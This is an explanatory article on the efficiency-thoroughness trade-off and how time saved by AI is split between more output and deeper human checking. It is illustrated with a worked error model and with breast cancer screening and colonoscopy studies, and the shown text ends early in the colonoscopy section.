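# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off when AI speeds up routine work

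## The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and how AI could shift it

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) is a principle from the study of safety at work. People and organisations have limited time and effort, and they cannot use the same hours to prepare and check a piece of work and to do it. They can balance speed and care, but they cannot maximise both at once. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on safety in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, set out the principle in a 2009 book to explain how ordinary, competent work sometimes ends in an accident.

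Artificial intelligence affects this trade-off because it reduces the time routine work takes. If a program takes five minutes to draft a letter that used to take a person twenty, somebody has to decide how to use the other fifteen. That time can go into reading the draft more closely and searching more widely for what it left out, or into producing more letters. Radiologists, lawyers and programmers all face some version of this choice, and there are reasonable arguments for expecting either outcome.

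### Preparing against doing

*Push and Pull* (2009), *AeroSafety World*'s review of Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle*, quotes his simplest statement of the principle. When demands for productivity are high, people reduce thoroughness until they meet the productivity goals, and when demands for safety are high, they reduce efficiency until they meet the safety goals. That wording gives neither side a built-in advantage, but Hollnagel thinks in the book that people usually sacrifice thoroughness in practice.

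Hollnagel (2013) gives a more exact version in *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides with the same title as the book. The trade-off is between the resources people spend on preparing an activity and those they spend on carrying it out. Thoroughness is time to think, which means recognising the situation, then choosing and planning, while efficiency is time to do. If people spend too much time thinking, they may have none left to act, so pending jobs pile up and new events go unnoticed. If they put too much into doing, the action may be badly prepared or wrong, because they overlooked a precondition or saw only the result they expected. An activity therefore needs some minimum of each. The book gives the example of a wild bird, which must put its head down to find food and lift it to watch for predators, and which dies if it gives up either.

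In his wording, thoroughness comes mostly before the act. When AI writes the draft, much of the thoroughness left to the person comes afterwards, as checking. A lawyer who writes a brief unaided does some of the thinking while writing it. If AI writes the brief, the lawyer has to do that thinking while reading, but could read it quickly and skip the thinking.

### "Normally OK, no need to check"

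People usually become less careful by following informal rules rather than by explicitly deciding to, and Hollnagel has collected dozens of these rules. Some concern the work itself, for example that it looks fine, that it is not really important, or that it is "normally OK, no need to check". Others concern colleagues, such as "will be checked by someone else" and "has been checked by someone else". If the first person in a chain relies on the former and the last person relies on the latter, nobody checks the work. Organisations have their own versions, such as meeting production targets, cutting redundancy, and what Hollnagel calls negative reporting, where staff report only what has gone wrong and the absence of a report is taken as good news.

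Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review for hospital staff, retells two cases from the book that illustrate the rules. In one, an oncologist who had 35 other patients that day diagnosed a farmer with stomach cancer. The farmer wanted to finish chemotherapy before the hay season and the oncologist was about to leave for a two-week conference, so they scheduled treatment before the final pathology report came back. The pathologist's diagnosis was lymphoma, which needed different treatment, but it appeared in small type on the report's second page, while the oncologist's clinical diagnosis appeared in large type on the first. The pathologist did not telephone about the mismatch. The report arrived before treatment began, but nobody noticed the lymphoma diagnosis. The patient received the wrong drugs and died five months later.

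In the other case, a vintage sightseeing aircraft had unreliable fuel gauges, so the crew dipped the tanks before flying as a safeguard. The main tanks usually held most of the fuel, but on this day they held only the reserve and the auxiliary tanks held the rest. Somebody mentioned this at the briefing but didn't stress it. The pilot asked whether a technician had dipped the main tanks, and the technician truthfully said yes. The engines failed soon after the flight began, and the crew made a successful emergency landing. The check was done and its result was accurate, but it didn't give the pilot the information needed that day. This kind of failure is harder to see on a form than a skipped check.

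Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, illustrates the trade-off with radio messages from controllers handling arrivals at Frankfurt airport. The standard message "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved" takes 4.7 seconds. Controllers actually say something closer to "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed", which takes 3.0 seconds even with the local greeting at the front. They save 1.7 seconds by dropping the name of the radar unit, the confirmation that it has identified the aircraft, and the words that mark the message as a clearance.

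Controllers send about 14 messages per arrival, not counting pilots' readbacks, and at peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive in an hour, so they send over 700 messages in that hour. Saving one second on each would free about 11 minutes. If every message were as long as the sample, the standard wording would fill 55 minutes of the hour and the short wording 35. The standard wording would therefore leave pilots almost no time for readbacks, which are themselves a check. The short wording makes each message less thorough but helps leave time for that check.

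### Why the trade-off is "never wrong in itself"

Hollnagel's most contentious claim is that making the trade-off is "never wrong in itself". He has two arguments for it.

One reason is that work stops without the trade-off. His evidence is the work-to-rule, in which staff follow every written procedure to the letter. This reduces output so reliably that unions use it as a mild kind of strike. Thoroughness also has no natural upper limit, since there is nearly always more information than anyone can use in the time available. According to the 2013 slides, emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies.

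The other argument is that the same behaviour produces both success and failure. Hollnagel borrows a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, in which a circular-saw operator lost his thumb after pushing a board past the blade with his fingers instead of a push stick. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without injury. Each time he made the same trade-off, and each time he got a little more evidence that it was safe. Someone using a program that drafts correctly nineteen times out of twenty gets similar evidence that it is safe to skip checking the drafts.

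However, people judge such choices by their outcomes. *A Tale of Two Stories*, a report on patient safety by Cook, Woods and Miller (1998), describes the standard experiment. Two groups read the same account of someone's work, but one group learns that it ended badly and the other that it ended well. The first group calls the work flawed while the second finds it acceptable, and the gap persists even when the experimenters warn readers about it. The report also points out that managers and regulators often reward higher output while demanding fewer failures, which leaves the person doing the work to find the balance and take the blame.

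All this supports a conclusion about blame, but it doesn't show that every split between speed and care is equally good, and Hollnagel doesn't claim that it does. A clinic that books 36 patients into an oncologist's day has chosen a split, and could choose a better one. In the book, he argues that asking everyone to be thorough everywhere would ruin productivity without necessarily improving safety. Organisations should instead insist on thoroughness where one part of a system hands work to another and both output and safety depend on the handover. A person accepting a draft from an AI system is taking part in such a handover.

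Hollnagel also argues that people make the trade-off and machines do not, unless their designers build it in. A machine then follows an algorithm, whereas a person uses rules of thumb and adjusts them to the situation. A language model with a limit on how long it may work on an answer has this kind of built-in trade-off (the engineer Lorin Hochstein has applied the principle to AI coding agents). Whoever set the limit did not know which answers would need more time, but the person reading the output may, which is one reason the reader's time matters so much.

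### Where released time goes

The principle as described so far doesn't settle what happens when the work itself gets faster. Safety researchers address this with a companion idea, the law of stretched systems. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, says roughly that every system runs at the limit of its capacity, and that as soon as an improvement comes along, people exploit it to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. Woods credits the idea to Jens Rasmussen and Lawrence Hirschhorn. Hollnagel credits it to Hirschhorn alone and adds that the point of each new improvement becomes "to stretch the system a bit further".

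Woods's main example is a passage from a review of the Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment that armies took into that war was meant to ease the operator's burden and reduce fatigue, but commanders used it to ask operators to do more, faster and in more complicated ways. Woods removed the military terms and remarked that the passage could equally have come from a study of hospitals or air traffic control.

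Two separate mechanisms seem to be at work, and they call for different remedies. In the first, which the Gulf War account shows, people higher up see spare capacity and claim it. Woods was still making this point in 2025. According to the summary of Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, a podcast interview, he said that leaders rarely use a new capability to lower the workload or build a buffer. Commoncog, a business website, describes the same temptation as wanting to "harvest" the time that improvement has freed. The second mechanism can operate without pressure from a manager. Hoffman (2005), in an essay written with Woods, imagines an office worker who wants good voice recognition to help her get through her email. She gets it, but so does everyone who writes to her, so the pace of correspondence rises and she ends up as overloaded as before. A manager can protect checking time from the first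 mechanism, but one firm's restraint achieves little against the second.

The law therefore predicts that time released by AI will turn into output. Air traffic control shows how strong the demand for output can be. SESAR, the European programme to modernise it, aimed to triple capacity, improve safety by a factor of ten, halve costs and cut environmental impact by 10 per cent, and Hollnagel asks whether anyone can meet all four targets at once. An organisation with goals like these will soon use eleven spare minutes an hour for more work.

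The time AI saves could instead go to thoroughness. Several of the informal rules justify shortcuts on the grounds that there is no time to do something now or that another way is much quicker. If AI cuts a task from twenty minutes to five, a worker can spend up to fifteen minutes on checks there was no time for before, without reducing output. Hollnagel also states that efficiency gives way when the demand for safety is stronger. A hospital or law firm that fears a lawsuit more than a backlog would therefore probably use the saved time to work more carefully.

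Research on factories describes a version of this in which the gains compound. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses more than a dozen detailed case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to examine why so many programmes to improve the way work is done fail. As Commoncog describes it, managers who put time into improving a process gain capability, which frees time for further improvement. But if cost and schedule pressure leads the firm to cut staff or raise its targets, the improvement fades.

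The loop exists, but it is fragile where the law of stretched systems would suggest. The title of Repenning's paper gives much of the reason. Everyone can see forty-eight finished letters by the end of the day, but only the person who caught a mistake at her desk knows about it. Cutting staff also counts as stretching. If the amount of work is fixed, as when a clinic has only so many patients to see, an employer can still take the released time by having fewer people do the work, and output figures won't show the change.

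### What to measure

Four terms help distinguish these outcomes. *Throughput* is the number of items completed in a given time. *Checking depth* is the time and effort a person spends verifying an item before accepting it. *Sign-off* is the act by which a responsible person accepts a piece of work as finished. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant material that is searched or examined. Checking depth and coverage can move in opposite directions. For example, a lawyer who slowly reads ten out of a thousand documents has high checking depth but only 1 per cent coverage.

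An *independent check* is a second examination made without relying on the first, so that the two are unlikely to miss the same error. A colleague who reads an AI summary and then skims the source to confirm it has not checked independently, because she already knows from the summary what to look for. An *escaped error* is one that passes every check and reaches the patient, the court or the user. The arithmetic below shows why escaped errors need to be counted both per item and in total.

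*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss problems the machine did not flag. It makes a review less thorough without making it shorter. For example, if two people each spend ten minutes checking a draft, the one who trusts it more finds fewer problems.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real workplace. A worker has a 480-minute day and tasks that take 20 minutes to do and 10 to check, so she completes 16. One task in ten contains an error before checking. Checking for *m* minutes catches a share 1 − exp(−*m*/10) of the errors, which means that the first minutes find the most and each later minute finds less. Ten minutes catches 63 per cent. The expected number of escaped errors in a day is then

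tasks × error rate × exp(−*m*/10),

which for the original day is 16 × 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.6. Now AI cuts the doing from 20 minutes to 5, and she or her employer chooses among three ways of filling the day.

| | Tasks a day | Checking per task | Errors caught | Escaped errors a day | Escaped per 100 tasks | Escaped a day if AI also halves the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 | 10 min | 63% | 0.59 | 3.7 | – |
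| AI, same output | 16 | 25 min | 92% | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| AI, same check | 32 | 10 min | 63% | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| AI, shorter check | 48 | 5 min | 39% | 2.9 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The same tool cuts escaped errors by more than three quarters or multiplies them by five, depending only on how she uses the time. On the 32-task day, each item gets the same check as before and is just as likely to be wrong, but twice as many errors escape because there are twice as many items. Whether the extra work justifies the extra errors depends on what the additional 16 tasks are. The error rate per item is the fairer measure if they are appointments for patients whom no doctor would otherwise have seen, while the total number of errors is fairer if they are additional filings that a court must read.

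Halving the error rate only brings the 32-task day back to the pre-AI total of escaped errors. The 48-task day now lets through about 3.0 errors per 100 tasks, down from 3.7 before AI, but its daily total is still two and a half times the old one. A manager who reports that quality has improved and another who reports that complaints have more than doubled could both be right. To bring the 48-task day back to the old total, the AI would have to cut the error rate to about 2 per cent, a fifth of its original level.

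A fourth, intermediate way to fill the day is to do 24 tasks and spend 15 minutes checking each. Output rises by half and escaped errors fall slightly, to 0.54. This is consistent with Hollnagel's principle that nobody can maximise speed and care together. A worker whose tools have improved can still have more of both than she used to, provided she doesn't use all the time saved to do more tasks.

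The model assumes that a minute of checking finds as many errors in an AI draft as in a person's. Automation bias or very fluent mistakes could make that false, and the model would then overstate AI's benefit. Suppose checking becomes half as productive, so that the 10 in the formula becomes 20. The 16-task day with 25 minutes of checking per task then lets through 0.46 errors, hardly better than before AI. Just to match the error rate before AI, she needs 20 minutes of checking per task, which uses up ten of the fifteen minutes that the tool saved. The model also assumes that corrections take no time and that all errors are equally serious, neither of which is true of chemotherapy.

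### Does the principle fit everything?

One complaint about ETTO is that it can explain any outcome once the outcome is known. If there was an accident, people were not thorough enough; if the work was late, they were too thorough; and if neither happened, they struck a sensible balance. Patient Safety Solutions liked the book but called the principle "a great concept looking for a useful application", expecting it to be most useful for designing new processes and predicting how people will respond to them. The law of stretched systems is open to the same charge, since any firm that has not raised its output could be one that will do so later. Hoffman and Woods present the law as a generalisation from evidence that holds "always", yet they concede at the end of their essay that its key concepts still need operational definitions and ways to be tested.

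The complaint is fair when people use the principle to explain an accident after the fact, as they often do in accident reports. It is much weaker once somebody measures throughput, checking depth, coverage and escaped errors separately, starting before the new tool arrives, because the results can then contradict the principle. If the tools and the working day stay the same, the trade-off implies that higher throughput reduces depth or coverage. If throughput rises and neither falls, either the principle is wrong about that workplace or the workplace had unnoticed slack. Experimenters can also impose the time pressure themselves, and those who have done so find that people check less under it.

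The law of stretched systems makes a prediction that is easier to disprove, about how departments will use the time AI saves. If a department adopts AI and a year later has the same staff, the same throughput and much deeper checks, the law did not hold there. A few such departments would be enough to show that it does not always hold.

However, checking time has to be measured per item. In the 48-task day above, the worker spends 240 of her 480 minutes checking, up from 160 before AI. Her employer could truthfully say that staff now spend half their time checking, up from a third, even though each piece of work gets half the scrutiny it used to and five times as many errors reach the people it is for.

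## Breast cancer screening with fewer human readings

Breast cancer screening suits these questions well because its organisers already record most of what matters, including how many mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) radiologists read, how many women they call back for more tests, and how many cancers are found later in women they had cleared. The work is also very repetitive. In southern Sweden, about five in every thousand women screened are found to have cancer, so nearly all the mammograms a radiologist reads show healthy breasts.

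### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images and a consensus meeting settles the doubtful cases. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A programme therefore needs roughly 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

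The second reading isn't always an independent check. In Germany, two radiologists make the initial readings separately, but in the Swedish region of Skåne the second radiologist can see what the first one decided.

The nearest thing to an escaped error is an *interval cancer*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Not all interval cancers result from mistakes, since some tumours grow between screenings and others don't show on a mammogram. In the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, and even a perfect reader would have missed many of the others.

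### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was, as far as its researchers know, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The hospital's imaging system assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did.

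In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist had read the images without them. The riskiest 1 per cent carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

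Only 7.2 per cent of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten were read by a single radiologist. Radiologists needed more than two years' experience to read alone.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
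| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared. The last three rows come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the university's announcement of it.

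The 44 per cent is a reduction in the number of readings, and nobody in the trial timed them. Radiologists who know that no colleague will check the images may well take longer over them, and consensus meetings take more time than ordinary readings. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI system, using past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. Readings fell by 46 per cent, but disagreements sent to arbitration rose by 60 per cent, and reader time fell by only 32 per cent. Their totals imply that they counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones. Although MASAI had hardly any extra consensus meetings, weighting its meetings in the same way would lower its saving from 44 per cent to about 38.

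The program's help may explain how radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with fewer readings. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but most were read once instead of twice. The program examined all of them and marked suspicious areas in the top three score groups. Hernström and colleagues also deliberately showed radiologists the scores to create what they call "a beneficial bias". They wanted low scores to make radiologists slower to raise a false alarm and high scores to make them search harder.

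That is a deliberate use of automation bias, and it could have gone wrong in either direction. At the high end, at least, the radiologists didn't simply follow the instruction to recall nearly all the women whose examinations carried the extra flag. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the single reading as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The trial supports single reading with this program, at this threshold, by experienced radiologists in a Swedish programme that recalls few women. It doesn't show that single reading is as good as double reading in general.

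### What the fall in interval cancers establishes

Lund University's announcement of the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reported 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI. The news site ecancer went further than the trial supports when it wrote that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Its researchers set the margin at 20 per cent. Gommers and colleagues estimated the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate with standard reading at 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

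The range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. For every 100,000 women screened, double reading left 176 interval cancers. The best estimate for AI-supported reading is 155, but the data are compatible with anything from about 114 to 208. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported reading isn't much worse than double reading, but only weak evidence that it is better. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel describes the fall as nonsignificant. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a fall of this size.

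In setting the margin, the planners also decided how much thoroughness they were prepared to lose for speed. With a margin of 20 per cent, a result compatible with up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women would still have passed. The rule for the interim safety check was looser. The lowest acceptable detection rate was three cancers per 1,000 women, against a usual rate of five, which according to Healthcare in Europe allowed for a possible fall in detection once most examinations had only one reader. As far as anyone can tell, screening did not become less thorough.

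The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. It came mainly from radiologists finding 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. In total, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same amount of disease, so, chance aside, most of the extra 65 must be cancers that would have surfaced later or would never have caused harm. Detecting cancers that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it would raise measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

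Some evidence counts against that worry. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to stay harmless, did not increase (three in each group). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, though the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three reports had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

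### Sixteen seconds for a "normal" mammogram

Germany's PRAIM study looked at a different way of saving effort, in which two radiologists still read every examination but software marked the ones that probably needed little attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI viewing software from the company Vara.

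The software put a "normal" tag on examinations it rated as very unlikely to show cancer. About 57 per cent got this tag, which appeared in the worklist before the radiologist opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, the software had a "safety net". The radiologist first read these images unaided. If she judged them clear, an alert marked the suspicious area, and she could change her mind or reject the alert.

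The safety net seems to have worked well. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, and doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls were about the same. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, which would account for most of that difference. Part of the gain was again in cancers confined to the ducts (1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without), so the doubt about overdiagnosis applies here too.

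The median reading took 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no label, and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. A German screening examination has four images, so half of the normal-tagged readings took less than about four seconds per image. Some took far longer, so their mean was 39 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for all other examinations.

Moving reading time from the normal-tagged examinations to the others looks sensible. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group. At the mean reading time, one radiologist would need about 84 hours to find each of those cancers, compared with a little over an hour for each cancer among the other examinations. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher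 than in the control group, and 15 per cent fewer women would have been recalled.

But those 20 cancers are only the ones that radiologists found. Comparing normal-tagged examinations in the two groups is a better test of whether the tag weakened the radiologists' check, since the software scored all the women but only radiologists using the AI viewer saw the result. Radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations when they could see the tag (13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 when they couldn't (23 per 100,000). At the second rate, they would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20.

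This is weak evidence against the 16-second reading because the counts are small and unadjusted. Radiologists could also choose their software for each examination, and one who noticed something suspicious had a reason to switch to the ordinary viewer, which was more convenient for the consensus meeting. That would have moved cancers out of the AI group. Radiologists also did not automatically clear the tagged examinations. They sent about 5 per cent of them to a consensus meeting in both groups, and recalled slightly more of them when they could see the tag. Interval cancers will be more informative, and the researchers plan to examine those after two to three years of follow-up.

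The study also had no way to time readings made without AI. An obviously healthy mammogram may have taken 16 seconds without the tag too, in which case the tag saved no time. The viewer's makers do seem to have expected people to speed up, since it has a separate tab that lines up the normal-tagged examinations one after another for "expedited reading".

Radiologists' freedom to switch viewers also affected the main result. Some read the normal-tagged examinations with AI and then changed software for the rest, which left a larger share of the cancers in the control group. The researchers discovered this during the study and replaced their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to examinations about equally likely to be read with or without AI. Before that adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference depends on the adjustment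 being right. Several checks supported it, but some of the authors work for Vara.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues give a reason for caution about studies of this type in their September 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. They pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found 22 per cent more cancers with AI (confidence interval 8 to 37 per cent). Three randomised or paired trials gave an increase of 13 per cent, with an interval from a 17 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise. The reviewers warn that confounding would produce this pattern. However, the randomised MASAI trial found 29 per cent more cancers, which is above both averages, so confounding can hardly explain the whole benefit.

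### When the AI reads first

In both MASAI and PRAIM, a radiologist who trusted the software too much could have missed a cancer. In an experiment in Strasbourg, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested how far radiologists trust such software (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 2026). They gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each acted as second reader and saw the suspicious areas that a first reader had marked. The first reader was randomly either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI program, and the marks looked the same in both cases. The second reader knew which it was for a randomly chosen half of the examinations.

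The second readers were more critical of the AI than of human first readers. With the correctness of the first reading held constant, their odds of reaching the right final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI had read first, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more first readings when they knew who had read first (19.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent when they didn't).

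Even so, final decisions were right for 80.8 per cent of breasts when the AI read first and for 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that it caught about as many cancers as the human first readers, but it raised far more false alarms, correctly clearing 71.5 per cent of healthy breasts on its own, compared with 84.5 per cent for the radiologists. The second readers corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than of the radiologists', but the AI made many more.

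Second readers' suspicion of the AI also led them to miss some cancers. In 13 readings they dismissed a real cancer that the AI had marked, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had marked. A second reading is also a fairly weak way to catch cancers that the first reader missed. Across the whole experiment, first readers, whether AI or radiologist, missed a cancer 52 times, and second readers caught only 20 of those.

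Nearly two in five of the women in this experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Radiologists who keep finding cancers are likely to stay more alert than those who rarely see one. The radiologists in the experiment had also read a summary of the AI's typical failures, had no earlier mammograms to compare, and were judging an AI set to a single threshold. One author works for the company that makes the AI. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can use AI without deferring to it, but weak evidence of how they would treat it after several thousand normal mammograms in a row.

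### The score that earns a second reader

Hollnagel remarks that machines make no trade-off unless their designers build one in, and this applies to MASAI. Someone had to choose the score at which an examination gets a second radiologist, and that choice fixed in advance how much human checking the programme would do.

The researchers had evidence for choosing a threshold of 10. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies with the same version of the program, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, as did 45 per cent of later interval cancers. A lower threshold would have been more cautious. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a simulation by Balta and colleagues in which only examinations with scores of 1 to 7 went to a single reader. This cut the workload by 32.6 per cent and missed none of the cancers that screening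 had found.

We can calculate how many human readings each threshold saves if we assume that 3.8 per cent of examinations go to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, as in MASAI's AI group, and that this percentage is the same at every threshold.

| Examinations read by two radiologists | Readings per 1,000 women | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,076 | – |
| Scores 8 to 10 (about 30%) | 1,376 | 34% |
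| Score 10 only (7.2%, as in MASAI) | 1,148 | 45% |
| None | 1,076 | 48% |

Nearly all the available saving in readings comes from dropping the second reader for low scores. Dropping the second reader for score 10 as well would save only another 72 readings per 1,000 women, and would do so in the group with most of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 8 would add 228 readings per 1,000 women, which a programme short of radiologists might not have enough staff for.

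Some cancers will score below whatever threshold is set. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a version of Transpara that, according to its manufacturer, has the same algorithm as MASAI's. Among 15,356 German women, 13 of the 115 cancers scored below 10. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of those scored 7, 6 and 2. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read each of these examinations, and that radiologist would have seen a reassuringly low score.

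The same study shows the opposite way to use the software. Two radiologists still read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and every examination that the AI scored 10 also went to the consensus meeting. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, which raised detection by 9.5 per cent. It also increased the cases for the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and the women recalled from 689 to 838, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer. The German study therefore added to the radiologists' work, whereas the Swedish trial cut it by almost half with essentially the same program and the same threshold.

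### Screening programmes that now use AI

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and that it is easy to start because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of AI in several screening workflows, also lists Hungary, the Capital Region of Denmark and some clinics in the United States as users.

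According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent and the reading workload fell by 33.5 per cent. Speed and accuracy also improved together in MASAI. The Danish figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same years may have contributed.

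The software's threshold for recalling women may need adjusting after it is connected. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently alongside radiologists at 12 London sites, they started with a threshold based on images from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8 per cent, and 12.3 per cent at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3 per cent. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The mix of women also changed from week to week, which made it hard to tell real drift from chance. A region that adopts MASAI's protocol therefore needs to monitor the threshold and, in the longer term, check whether its radiologists keep their skill at reading without a score.

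Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time saved on more complex work with patients, but MASAI did not track how they used it. Wider screening could take up much of that time. Eisemann and colleagues note that recent guidelines also recommend mammography for women in their forties and early seventies. If Germany extended screening from ages 50–69 to ages 45–74, and each year of age contributed equally many women, radiologists would have 50 per cent more examinations to read. With the same number of readings per woman as in MASAI, they would still do about 16 per cent fewer readings than double reading requires for the current age group.

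## Colonoscopy with AI polyp detection

AI replaced most of the second readings in the MASAI trial, but in colonoscopy it adds to the doctor's search without taking over any of the work. An endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still has to steer the camera, decide whether the box contains a real polyp, and remove it, so the software frees no time for more patients.

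The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it cannot help with parts of the bowel that the doctor passes over. It is also not a fully independent check. In an experiment with recorded clips, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (*The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, 2022) found that four of the five polyps the software took longest to detect were also among the five that took people longest.

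The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the lining as they draw the camera out, is closer to a measure of thoroughness. Doctors find more adenomas when they take longer, but *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* notes that detection rates vary greatly even among endoscopists who take adequate time.

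### Detection in trials and in routine practice

AI increased the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by 8.1 percentage points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, according to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Sánchez describes two of the larger gains in individual trials, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in one of 1,058.

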